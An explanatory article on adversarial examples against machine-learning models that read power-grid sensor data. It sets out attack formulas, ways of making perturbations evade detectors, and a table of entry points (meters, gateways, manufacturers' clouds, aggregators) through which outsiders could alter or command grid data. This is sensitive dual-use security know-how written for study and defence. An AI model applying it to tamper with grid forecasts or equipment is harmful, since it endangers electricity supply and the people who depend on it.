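# Adversarial examples in power-grid sensor data, and how connected devices widen the attack surface

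## What is an adversarial example when the input is a stream of grid measurements?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the best-known cases, changes too faint to see can make an image classifier label an ordinary photograph as an ostrich. In a power grid, the inputs are measurements and forecasts instead of pixels, such as megawatts, voltages, wind speeds or tomorrow's predicted sunshine. Grid operators rely on this data to match generation to demand from moment to moment. A growing share of the software that turns measurements into forecasts and alarms consists of learned models, which are programs whose parameters come from fitting past data rather than from an engineer's equations.

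### From a solar farm to a dispatch target

Grid data comes from many kinds of device with different owners. Substations report voltages, currents and switch positions every few seconds through the operator's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Smart meters record each customer's electricity use, typically every 15 or 30 minutes. Phasor measurement units sample voltage and current many times a second and stamp each sample with satellite time, so a control room can compare measurements taken at the same instant in distant places. Inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current, report their output and status. Weather forecasts come from outside the power industry.

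The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the grid in the south and east of the country. Its *Australian Wind Energy Forecasting System and Australian Solar Energy Forecasting System* (2023) explains in detail how such data becomes a decision. It describes the path of a solar farm's reading roughly as follows.

About 30 seconds before each five-minute dispatch interval, the forecasting system captures the solar farm's live feed: its present output, the sunlight falling on the panels, the number of inverters available and any limit set by the plant's own controls. If nothing is holding the farm's output down, the forecast starts from present output. Otherwise, the system uses a fitted power curve to estimate what the farm could produce from the sunlight and inverter count, and takes the higher of that estimate and the present output. It then forecasts the power available five and a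 half minutes ahead.

AEMO then takes the lower of this forecast and the maximum that the owner has offered to the market. It enters that figure into the dispatch engine, an optimisation program that also uses every generator's price bids and the limits of the network. The engine produces a target in megawatts and a flag indicating whether the farm must stay at or below the target or may produce as much as the sunlight allows. For forecasts from hours to eight days ahead, AEMO replaces live measurements with weather predictions that it buys from several commercial providers.

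Since a trial began in 2018, owners of wind and solar plants have also been able to submit their own five-minute forecasts for use in dispatch, as AEMO's *Participant Forecasting* explains. Some of the models developed in that work use machine learning and read a plant's live SCADA feed, according to PV Tech's *Machine learning boosts solar forecasting to ease grid pressures in Australian study*. Sensor readings therefore already enter learned models, whose outputs enter an optimisation that sends targets to power plants.

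An accident has shown that a bad forecast can disturb the grid's frequency. On 19 August 2025 a glitch at one forecasting vendor gave many plants a forecast of 0 MW. No flag required them to stay at their targets, so they kept generating. WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*, an article on a website that follows the Australian market, describes the result as "phantom" production, meaning power that flowed into the grid but was missing from the dispatch engine's calculations. Frequency rose above its normal band and stayed there for about 25 minutes, according to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025). A forecast of zero for a solar farm in the middle of the day is easy to notice. An attacker using an adversarial example would aim for a less visible error.

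Operators have fallbacks for data that is plainly missing or wrong. In March 2025, AEMO's own wind and solar forecasting systems failed from 4 pm until the next morning, and SCADA figures filled the gap, according to WattClarity's *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* (2025). AEMO can also suppress a forecast that looks grossly inaccurate. Plausible errors are harder to handle. Each SCADA signal carries a quality flag, but AEMO warns that a signal can freeze while its flag still reads "good", and that the operator may then dispatch too much or too little from the plant.

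### What learned models do in a grid

Two of the main uses of learned models in power grids are forecasting and attack detection. Forecasting models predict demand, wind, solar output and prices. Detection models raise an alarm when measurements or network traffic depart from learned patterns.

The third, stability assessment, means predicting whether the grid would hold together after a sudden fault, such as the loss of a large line. Engineers can simulate the seconds after each possible fault, but there are many faults and the simulations are slow. A model trained on earlier simulations can make the prediction almost at once. In their review of the field, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) cite iTesla, a project that built such a tool from decision trees for the European transmission system, and a similar tool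 that engineers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans.

The harm from a misled model depends on its job. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering body IEEE, lists wrong generation schedules and reserve plans as the consequence for forecasting, and undetected cyberattacks for security models. A misled stability model could classify a fragile grid as secure. The attacker's task also differs. A detector or stability model usually gives a yes-or-no answer, so the attacker has to push its score across a threshold, whereas a forecaster outputs a number, so shifting it by any amount is a partial success.

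### The basic terms

Write x for the list of readings that a model receives, f for the model and y for the correct answer. The attacker looks for a list of small changes, δ, that makes the output f(x + δ) as wrong as possible, while no single change exceeds a limit:

maximise the error between f(x + δ) and y, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Some studies also limit how many readings the attacker can change. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, distinguish untargeted attacks, which push the output away from the true value in any direction, from targeted attacks, which push it towards a value the attacker chooses.

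*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) ties ε, the limit on how much an image may be changed, to the precision of the sensor, because a model should not respond to a change too small for the sensor to record. Grid studies have no agreed standard. A change to grid measurements goes unnoticed if it passes the operator's checks and looks like ordinary variation, and both depend on the system. Researchers therefore choose ε themselves, and a figure for the damage is hard to interpret unless the study also reports ε.

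Attacks also differ in timing. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, while poisoning alters the data used to train it. The two are fairly separate for images, but grid measurements that serve as model inputs are often used later as training data. AEMO updates its wind-farm power curves daily from the farms' own measurements, so a run of false readings might mislead that day's forecast and then, if it wasn't filtered out during data selection, distort the power curve used for later forecasts.

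The last pair of terms describes what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and sees at most its inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker without access to the target can train a surrogate model and prepare changes that mislead it, hoping they will also mislead the target.

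Specialists disagree on how much weight white-box results deserve. NIST concedes that white-box tests rest on very strong assumptions but values them because they expose a system to the worst case. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023), a survey, excludes white-box attacks as less realistic against physical infrastructure. Both positions are reasonable, because white-box tests help show how severe an attack could be but are much less useful for judging how likely it is.

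### Why a chosen error does more than an accidental one

A small calculation shows why changes of 1% can matter to a model that handles noisy sensor data every day.

A simple forecaster might predict the next hour's demand by multiplying each of the last 24 hourly readings by a fixed weight and adding the results. Suppose fourteen of the weights are +0.25 and ten are −0.25. The weights sum to 1, so if demand has been 100 MW all day, the forecast is also 100 MW.

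Now suppose an attacker can change each reading by 1 MW, which is 1% of that common scale. The attacker raises the fourteen readings with positive weights and lowers the ten with negative weights. Each change raises the forecast by 0.25 MW, so the total rise is 24 × 0.25 = 6 MW. In general, the shift as a fraction of the common scale is 0.01 × Σ|w|, where Σ|w| is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that sum is 6, so the shift is 6%.

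Accidental errors of the same size do far less:

| What happens to the 24 readings | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Each moves 1% in the direction of its weight | 6% |
| Each moves 1% up or down at random, independently | about 1.2% (one standard deviation) |
| All move 1% upwards together, as after a shared calibration fault | 1% |

The random errors mostly cancel, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.25 × √24, or about 1.2%. They would produce the attacker's full 6% rise only if all 24 raised the forecast, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. A forecaster that runs once an hour would meet that case by chance about once in 1,900 years, but the attacker can produce it every hour.

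This argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who applied it to pixels rather than meter readings. They showed that if each input can change by at most ε, the output of a linear model can shift by at most ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The shift from random errors typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. If the weights are equal in size, chosen errors therefore shift the output √n times as far as random ones, which is about five times as far for 24 inputs and ten times for 100. The attacker needs to know only the signs of the weights.

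An ordinary accuracy test therefore reveals little about this weakness, because it uses natural data with natural noise and so measures something like the 1.2%. A forecaster can have an excellent record over years of readings from imperfect meters and still be vulnerable to the 6%.

Experiments with images show an even wider gap between the effects of chosen and random distortion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, chosen distortion with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of classification to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

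The arithmetic is exact only for linear models, and most modern forecasters are neural networks, which are nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the explanation to carry over. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because the networks it tested were markedly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The 24-input example is therefore best taken as proof that small changes can add up, not as a full explanation of why deep networks fail. In a network, the direction in which an attacker should shift each input also varies with the data, and attackers usually calculate it from the model's gradient, its slope with respect to each input.

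### How this relates to false data injection

Power engineers use the term "false data injection" for putting falsified measurements into a control system, whether or not a learned model reads them. Kortmann and Cramer note that authors often use it interchangeably with "adversarial attack", although the latter term comes from machine learning. "False data injection" comes from research on state estimation, the calculation that turns many noisy measurements into one consistent picture of the grid's voltages and flows. A standard check, bad-data detection, rejects measurements that fit this picture too poorly, and the original problem was whether an attacker could get false values past it.

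False data injection and adversarial examples overlap, but either can occur without the other. False data injection means putting false values into the grid's measurements, while an adversarial example is a small change to a model's input that causes an error. Someone who slightly alters a few meter readings so that a neural network misjudges tomorrow's demand has done both. Feeding large but mutually consistent false values to a state estimator is only false data injection, because there is no trained model to fool and the changes need not be small. Someone who slightly alters a purchased weather forecast on its way to a wind-power model has made an adversarial example without falsifying any grid measurement.

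If a learned detector guards the state estimator, an attacker can also combine the two methods, starting with a false data injection and adding a small perturbation to hide it from the detector. Unlike an image attack, this one must also get past the older bad-data check. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that the check will catch the combined change unless it agrees with the physical laws behind the measurements.

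### From spam and images to power systems

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST dates early demonstrations to 2004, when researchers showed that altered messages could get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to construct such inputs for neural networks. One of them, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that an image made to fool one network often fooled another with a different design or different training images, which makes surrogate models useful to an attacker. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues gave the linear explanation and a method fast enough to produce adversarial examples in bulk, for attacking models or training them to resist.

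Research on adversarial examples reached power systems in 2018, when Chen, Tan and Deka published *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* In the main one of their two experiments, they simulated a twelve-storey office building in Seattle over a year and trained a neural network to forecast its energy use from temperatures, occupancy and other sensor data. They then trained a surrogate model, used it to find the most damaging changes, and applied those changes to the original forecaster's inputs, altering only a tenth of the entries.

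On clean data, the forecasts were off by 5.29% on average. At the smallest budget, the average error rose to 25.90%, although the temperature data had changed by only 0.35% on average and the occupancy data by 2.44%. This result is more worrying than the one at the largest budget, where the error reached 55.37% but occupancy changed by more than 12%, which an attentive building manager might well notice.

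The second experiment used a classifier that sorts voltage waveforms into normal ones and three kinds of disturbance. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% on clean signals to 67.5% after changes to 40% of each signal. These changes were larger than those in the first experiment but had a weaker effect, so this model was much less fragile than the first.

Chen and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the surrogate needed no access to the target model. But it needed data from the same building, which puts the attack closer to grey-box in NIST's scheme. The building was simulated, the forecasting test covered one week, and they measured damage as forecast error, with no grid operator acting on the forecasts.

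## How do attacks on time series differ from attacks on images?

Researchers first attacked forecasting models with formulas designed for images. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) applied two of them to forecasts of a household's electricity use. *Fre-CW* (2025), which attacks forecasts through their frequency content, still observed that most attack designs in the field came from images. The borrowed formulas do raise forecast errors. But a photograph is complete when the attacker gets it, whereas sensor readings keep arriving, and the formulas do not account for several limits that this places on an attacker.

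### The two standard formulas

The gradient-sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images, changes every reading once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the list of readings, f(x) the model's output, y the correct answer and ε the perturbation budget. L is the loss, which grows with the model's error. For a forecaster, it is usually the squared difference between f(x) and y. The gradient, ∇ₓL, contains a slope for each reading, which is the rate at which the loss would grow if that reading rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so readings with a positive slope rise by the full budget and readings with a negative slope fall by it.

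For the linear forecaster with 24 readings, this gives the same result as the earlier calculation. Each slope has the same sign as the reading's weight if the forecast is already too high, and the opposite sign if it is too low. The attack therefore pushes the forecast further in the direction of its existing error.

A neural network's slopes change as the readings change, so one large step can go astray. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

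x⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ = Clip[ x⁽ᵐ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵐ⁾), y)) ]

Here x⁽ᵐ⁾ is the altered list after m steps, starting from the genuine readings, and α is the step size. If a reading is more than ε from its genuine value, Clip moves it back to the nearest permitted value. A common variant, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within ε of the genuine readings.

Mode and Hoque compared a single-step attack with one that takes 200 small steps, using three kinds of neural network that predicted hourly consumption from seven measured quantities. With the same limit on how much the inputs could change, the single-step attack raised the error by 11–20%, and the 200-step attack raised it by 22–26%.

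### Untargeted and targeted attacks on a forecast

Both formulas are untargeted as written, meaning they push the output away from the correct answer, y. Someone attacking an image classifier can find y by looking at the picture. For a forecasting model, y might be tomorrow's demand, which nobody knows yet when the model runs.

*Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the right label for a classifier's input can use the model's own answer instead. This works because a classifier is rarely completely certain, so the slope of its loss is rarely zero. The same method fails on a forecaster because the squared difference between a forecast and itself is zero, its minimum, so every slope is zero and the sign function gives no direction. To attack electricity price forecasts, Kortmann and Cramer add a little random noise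 to the model's forecast and use the result in place of the true value.

An attack that uses the model's own forecast in place of the true value pushes the output away from that forecast, which can move it closer to the truth. If the model forecasts 100 MW and demand turns out to be 104 MW, an attack that raises the forecast to 103 MW makes it more accurate. Experiments on historical data can avoid this by looking up the true value, but a real attacker would not have it.

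In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output, ŷ, uses it in place of the true value y, and subtracts each step instead of adding it, so that the forecast moves towards ŷ. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know y. Kortmann and Cramer construct ŷ by reflecting the day's forecast prices about their mean and tripling the swings, so that hours forecast to be cheap look expensive. An attacker can also aim simply to push the forecast up or down. The direction matters because too low a demand forecast can leave a grid short of generation, while too high a forecast mostly wastes money.

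### Acting before the later readings exist

*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how streaming data limits an attacker, who can see only the data that has already arrived and alter only what is still to come. An attacker who waits to see more of the signal therefore has less of it left to change.

Gong and colleagues attacked a model that recognises ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each lasting a hundredth of a second. A search program that had the whole recording in advance chose when to play them, and changed the model's answer in up to 90.5% of cases. The researchers then trained a neural network to make the same choices as the recording played, and it succeeded in up to 43.5% of cases.

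Missing future data explains only part of that gap. The network's timing differed from the search program's by 0.114 seconds on average, and the difference would still have been 0.109 seconds if the network had processed the whole recording first. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation, which better training might reduce. Electricity demand also follows daily and weekly patterns, so the next hour of demand is probably easier to predict than the rest of a half-spoken word. An attacker who can rewrite stored data avoids much of the restriction, because they can change the model's whole input just before it makes a forecast.

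### One false reading, many forecasts

A forecasting model usually takes a sliding window of readings as input, such as the last 24 hourly readings. Each hour, the newest reading enters the window and the oldest drops out. A false reading therefore affects 24 successive forecasts, moving back one position each time, and the model may weight it differently at each position.

This weakens the attack in the 24-reading example, which raised the forecast by 6 MW by matching the sign of each change to the sign of the reading's weight. An hour later, every reading has moved along one place, so repeating the full rise would generally mean falsifying the same readings again with different values. An attacker who can falsify each reading only once, as it arrives, cannot do this. A reading raised by 1 MW adds a total of 1 MW across the 24 forecasts that use it, because the weights sum to 1. In the long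 run, the upward shift can therefore average no more than 1 MW per forecast. The attacker can still raise the forecast by the full 6 MW for one chosen hour, or make some forecasts too high and others too low.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this restriction weakens an attacker who knows the model completely. One test used road-traffic data, a model that reads 96 past values, and changes of up to 10% of each value. When the attacker could give the same reading a different false value in every window, most of the gradient-based methods raised the mean squared error by 60–105%. When each reading had to keep a single false value, the best method, which Su and colleagues designed, raised the error by 15.5%. It adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading before it chooses the change.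 The older methods raised the error by less than 4%, but Su and colleagues had adapted them crudely, by picking one of the conflicting values at random.

On electricity consumption data, the consistent attack raised the squared error of four models by an average of 26%, ranging from 15% to 56%. When Su and colleagues prepared the changes on a surrogate model, the other models' error rose by an average of only 8%. Both figures overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice, because the method uses windows that contain later readings and compares forecasts with the true future values.

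Many published attacks treat each window separately. They require control of the model's input every time it makes a forecast, so they probably overstate what someone could do by tampering with a meter.

### Spikes and impossible values

Edges and texture in a photograph help hide faint speckle, but minute-by-minute electricity demand is usually much smoother. Suppose three successive readings are 100.0, 100.2 and 100.4 MW, and the gradient-sign method changes them by +1, −1 and +1 MW. The new readings, 101.0, 99.2 and 101.4 MW, are each within about 1% of the true values, but the series now jumps by about 2 MW a minute instead of 0.2 MW. Pialla and colleagues found such sawtooth patterns, and isolated spikes, in attacks on time series and considered them easy to see.

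Researchers disagree about whether taking smaller steps makes an attack stealthier. Kortmann and Cramer, like Mode and Hoque, regard the iterative method as stealthier than the single-step method. Pialla and colleagues attribute the sawtooth pattern to the iterative method's clipping, which leaves many readings exactly ε above or below their genuine values. The number of steps may explain some of the disagreement, since Pialla and colleagues took 1,000 and Kortmann and Cramer took ten.

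Whether a value in grid data is possible can also depend on context. Any pixel brightness within the permitted range can occur anywhere in a photograph, but a solar farm that can produce 40 MW at noon can't do so at midnight. Kortmann and Cramer delete night-time changes to solar forecasts for this reason. Measurements from connected parts of a grid must also agree with one another under the laws of power flow.

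### How researchers make the changes harder to notice

*GENADA* (2026), a study of attacks on time-series classifiers, names temporal dependence, smoothness and feasibility as constraints that matter more for sequences than for images. Several attacks now include at least one of these constraints.

**Smoothness.** Pialla and colleagues add a penalty that grows when neighbouring readings receive different changes. To compare the results, they score a series by the average of

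(xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

over all times t. A straight line scores zero, and so do the three genuine demand readings above. The falsified ones score (101.0 − 198.4 + 101.4)² = 16. On almost all of the 128 datasets in a standard collection, the penalty made the attack succeed less often than the same attack without it. Datasets with naturally smooth series were among the hardest to attack this way, which is mildly good news for anyone protecting demand data.

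How much an attack weakens when it has to be smooth also depends on the model. Suppose the 24-reading forecaster gives positive weights to the latest fourteen hours and negative weights to the ten before. The most damaging change is then level except for a single step. If the positive and negative weights are thoroughly mixed, the most damaging change is a sawtooth, and a smooth change of the same size shifts the forecast by little more than the 1 MW that comes from raising every reading together.

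Two otherwise identical demand curves differ at every point during the morning rise if one runs 15 minutes late. Dynamic time warping, an elastic distance, allows a point in one series to match an earlier or later point in the other. It measures the total difference under the best matching that keeps the points in order. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) uses this distance to limit the attacker, and proves that it allows every change that straight-line distance allows at the same limit, as well as others.

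Their experiments also show a problem with using ordinary distance to limit attacks. In WISDM, a dataset of motion-sensor recordings, some signals from different classes were no more than 2 units apart, but standard attacks succeeded on more than 70% of signals only when the allowed change was at least 2 units. A change that large could turn a recording into a genuine example of another class, making the model's new answer correct.

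Elastic distance seems a poor fit for grid forecasting, where timing matters. A 15-minute delay in a solar farm's output spans three of AEMO's dispatch intervals, and readings from a neighbouring farm could reveal it. The measure makes more sense for classifying voltage disturbances, where the shape of the waveform may matter more than exactly when it starts.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, argue that changes to a whole time series are more visible than changes to a whole image, and favour altering a few sensitive points. An existing method, nVITA, finds those points by trial and error, which can take thousands of queries to the target model. Xiao and colleagues trained a small network on nVITA's results to produce similar changes with far fewer queries. But Pialla and colleagues point out that misleading a model by altering a single reading takes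 an extreme value, which is conspicuous.

### INTARG: choosing when to attack

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that runs in real time and makes only sparse changes. The attacker knows the forecasting model but has only a limited stretch of recent data. The forecaster predicts the next value of household electricity use, measured minute by minute, and a companion model gives a range that should contain the true value. The attacker alters the input only when that range is among roughly the widest tenth of recent ranges.

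The researchers tested INTARG on about two million readings from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 homes in the Austin area of Texas. For comparison, they ran, at a similar attack rate, the attack from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024), which does not select which time steps to alter. Forecast errors under INTARG were up to 2.17 times as large for the single household and up to 2.42 times as large for the Austin homes, with changes at fewer than 10% of time steps.

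These multiples compare one attack with another, so they don't show how much INTARG worsened the forecasts. The researchers measured errors only at the attacked minutes and gave no error for the same minutes without an attack. That comparison matters because INTARG may pick minutes that are hard to forecast anyway, many of them at peak demand. The paper treats a wide range as a sign of high confidence, but a wide range normally means that the model is unsure.

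The errors under the iterative method point the same way:

| Budget (ε), on data scaled from 0 to 1 | One household: INTARG | One household: comparison attack | Austin homes: INTARG | Austin homes: comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.241 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 0.289 | 0.177 |

For the single household, tripling the budget more than doubled the error under the comparison attack but raised it by only 11% under INTARG. The false data probably did not cause most of INTARG's error, because a larger budget would then have made more difference.

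INTARG also made attacks harder to detect. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector that examines how an input's neighbours are arranged inside the model. They scored it with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1 (perfect). With the iterative method at the smallest budget, the score on the single household fell from 0.434 under the comparison attack to 0.248 under INTARG. The detector still caught many of the attacks, according to the researchers, but it also flagged many clean readings, so its alarms would be too unreliable for an operator to act on.

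INTARG leaves the input clean whenever the range is too narrow to trigger an attack, which seems to mean that false values can disappear from the window a minute after they appear. A tampered meter could not easily reproduce this behavior.

### Is a limit on each reading a sensible measure of stealth?

In attacks on images, ε limits the size of the change as a proxy for whether a human viewer would notice it. Researchers often use human judgement as the standard because people recognise images so well, but Pialla and colleagues note that this standard does not carry over to time series, which are harder to interpret by eye. For an attack on grid data, passing the operator's checks matters more than looking right on a graph.

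The size of ε is itself ambiguous for sensors. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that sensor readings lack the fixed scale of pixels, so they set their limit in standard deviations. Other studies scale it differently. Consider a solar farm whose output ranges from 0 to 100 MW with a standard deviation of 30 MW. An ε of 0.1 would permit these changes:

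| What ε is a fraction of | At noon, output 80 MW | At midnight, output 0 MW |
|---|---|---|
| The reading itself (Su and colleagues) | 8 MW | 0 MW |
| The range of the data (Xiao and colleagues) | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| The standard deviation (Tariq and colleagues) | 3 MW | 3 MW |

At noon, the loosest of the three rules allows more than three times as much change as the strictest, and two of the three would allow solar power at midnight.

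A limit on the change to each reading is still useful. It is simple to state, and if it is smaller than the meter's normal error, nobody can detect the change by inspecting one reading alone. But it is inadequate as the only measure of stealth because it ignores the order of the readings. A steady 1% offset and a 1% sawtooth stay within the same limit, but a check on the rate of change could catch the sawtooth and miss the offset. Comparison with a second meter might eventually reveal the offset.

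Smoothness scores and counts of altered readings each fill part of this gap. A more direct test would be to run the falsified data through the operator's own checks and report how many attacks they catch at a stated false-alarm rate. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues come closest to this, although their detector is a research method rather than a utility's own screening. Results from such a test would apply only to one operator's checks, so comparisons between studies would still depend on ε and on what it is a fraction of.

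## Where can outsiders read or change the data that grid models use?

Research on the attacks described so far mostly used stored datasets, which were easy to access. On a real grid, a reading passes through equipment belonging to several companies, and sometimes a household, before it reaches a model. The point where an outsider gets in along that path determines what they can do to the reading.

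### Reading, altering, blocking and commanding

Kellerer, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks on the Siemens S7 Protocol Using an Industrial Control System Testbed*, describe the normal exchange between a control centre and a renewable plant. The centre sends an on-off signal and a target power. The plant tries to meet the target and reports its actual output, which the centre uses to balance supply and demand. This exchange crosses public networks in many grids. Someone who gains access to it might be able to do up to four things.

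Reading sensor data changes nothing on the grid, but an attacker can use past data to train a surrogate model and current data to time an attack.

An attacker who can alter the data could, for example, make the control centre receive a report of 70 MW when the plant is producing 80 MW. Attackers normally need this access to use an adversarial example.

Attackers can block reports from reaching grid operators. When attackers hit about 30 Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025, operators lost some visibility of the plants, but nobody directly manipulated generation, according to pv magazine's *Polish grid attack reveals cyber-insurance gap for battery storage* (2026). Missing reports are easier to notice than the frozen signals that AEMO warns about.

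An attacker who can send commands to the plant can change its actual output. If the attacker cuts output to 70 MW, the plant's report of 70 MW is true, and comparing it with a second meter will show no discrepancy.

One kind of access doesn't imply the others. A public web page showing a plant's output may let people read the data but not change it. Someone with access to a weather supplier's system might be able to change the data there, but can't use that access to command a power plant.

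### The entry points and their owners

Zografopoulos and colleagues divide the grid into three layers. The physical layer contains the equipment that generates, stores and delivers energy. In the cyber layer, millions of devices at the grid's edge exchange measurements and control signals. The business layer consists of markets, prices and policy. The layers are tightly coupled, so a false measurement can change a market schedule, which changes how power plants operate.

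*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a different three-layer scheme, based on how data flows. Smart meters and other end devices send raw readings to local control centres, which combine them and forecast demand. Virtual power plants, which represent many small sites in the electricity market, use the forecasts to decide what to bid and when to run their batteries and generators.

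An attacker at a meter tries to falsify readings enough to push a later forecast outside the operator's tolerance. A local centre holds data from many devices, so an attacker there can make smaller and more plausible changes, including a slow drift. At a virtual power plant, an attacker might send false commands, or forge logs or flood the auditors with records so that it takes longer to discover who did what.

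Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls or impersonates some meters and communication endpoints and can query the forecasting model, but never gains administrative control of the forecasting system. This limit is sensible for research on adversarial examples, because an attacker with administrative control could probably replace the forecast directly.

The map below is arranged by owner because neither scheme is meant to show who owns each part. A manufacturer's cloud service, for instance, exchanges data directly with devices in people's homes and may bypass the local control centre. The map shows what access might allow in principle, and individual systems differ.

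| Entry point | Usual owner | Data that passes | Models that may read it | What access might allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices: meters, inverters, plant sensors | Utilities (meters), households and plant owners | Consumption, output, voltage, device status | Demand and solar forecasts, anomaly detectors | Reading, altering or blocking one site's data; commanding an inverter |
| Gateways and cellular links | Plant owners, installers, telecom companies | Readings going out, power targets coming in | The same models, and dispatch forecasts for large plants | All four, at one site or at every site on a shared network |
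| Manufacturers' clouds and phone apps | Equipment manufacturers | Output histories, settings, software updates | Forecasts by any company that takes its data from the cloud | All four, possibly for every connected device of that make |
| Aggregators | Virtual power plant companies | Site forecasts, logs, alarms, balancing orders | Demand and price forecasts, battery scheduling | All four, for every site in the portfolio |
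| Grid operators' systems | Transmission and distribution companies | Measurements from the whole network | Demand forecasts, attack detectors, stability models | All four, on the largest scale |
| Outside feeds | Weather and forecasting companies | Temperature, wind and sunshine forecasts, ready-made plant forecasts | Demand, wind and solar forecasts | Reading, altering or blocking, but not commanding |

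### From a few large plants to many small ones

Power systems traditionally communicated with large generators and the utilities' own equipment over dedicated channels, according to a roadmap from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Solar systems often communicate with grid operators and aggregators over the public internet instead. There are also far more of them now. Solar capacity in the European Union grew from 86 GW in 2015 to 406 GW in 2025, according to Clubic's *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*.

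Some of this connectivity is deliberate. According to a briefing for the German parliament, the Bundestag, a grid operator can turn down a solar plant to prevent an overload only if the plant can be controlled remotely. German law requires remote control for some plants, depending partly on their size and age. Remote control also saves labour, and one specialist in distribution grids told DW that nobody could run millions of renewable units manually.

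As a result, many parties have access to the same plant, including manufacturers, installers, aggregators, service providers and grid operators, according to pv Europe. KACO new energy (2026), an inverter manufacturer owned by Siemens, identifies at least seven points of attack in a solar park. It says the park's central controller alone may be open to its manufacturer, the grid operator and the company that sells the electricity. KACO has a commercial interest in this list, which presents manufacturers' clouds as a risk, because it doesn't run one. Outside vendors can also have access that operators don't know about, especially after a new parent company buys a parts manufacturer, according to IT Brew's *Why rooftop solar panels are vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026).

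Old equipment makes the problem worse. Eckhart and Übermasser (2025), in *Cybersicherheit kritischer Infrastrukturen*, estimate that industrial control equipment lasts 15–30 years and receives security updates less than once a year, while office computers last three to seven years and receive updates weekly. A device can therefore stay in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Outside the power industry, attackers have disrupted refrigeration systems in several EU countries since October 2026, according to CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026). Clubic reports that most of the devices hit in French supermarkets were old models that the manufacturer no longer updated.

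Responsibility for security has become fragmented too. In November 2026 SektorCERT, the Danish energy sector's cybersecurity centre, warned that attackers could get into the grid through vulnerable rooftop solar panels, according to Dagens PS's *Solcellerna på taket kan vara hackarens väg in*. Jørgen Christensen, technical director of the trade body Green Power Denmark, said Denmark was very well prepared to protect large plants, but he was increasingly worried about small ones, where responsibility lies more with private owners and local associations.

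Danish security rules introduced in 2025 apply to companies and others that handle more than 25 MW, according to Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026). That equals 2,500 homes with 10 kW of panels each, so the rules don't cover individual households. NREL's *Supply Chain Cybersecurity Recommendations for Solar Photovoltaics* puts the threshold for the mandatory US standards at 75 MW, which excludes most solar installations and all individual home systems.

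### What researchers have found in solar equipment

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the security company Modat searched for solar and wind systems that anyone can reach over the internet. They found 7,942 solar systems, ranging from single devices to software that controls a whole solar park, according to PV Tech's *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*. Many still had their default settings. Including wind power, the total was 8,547 systems in 35 countries, according to Dagens PS's *Omställningen*.

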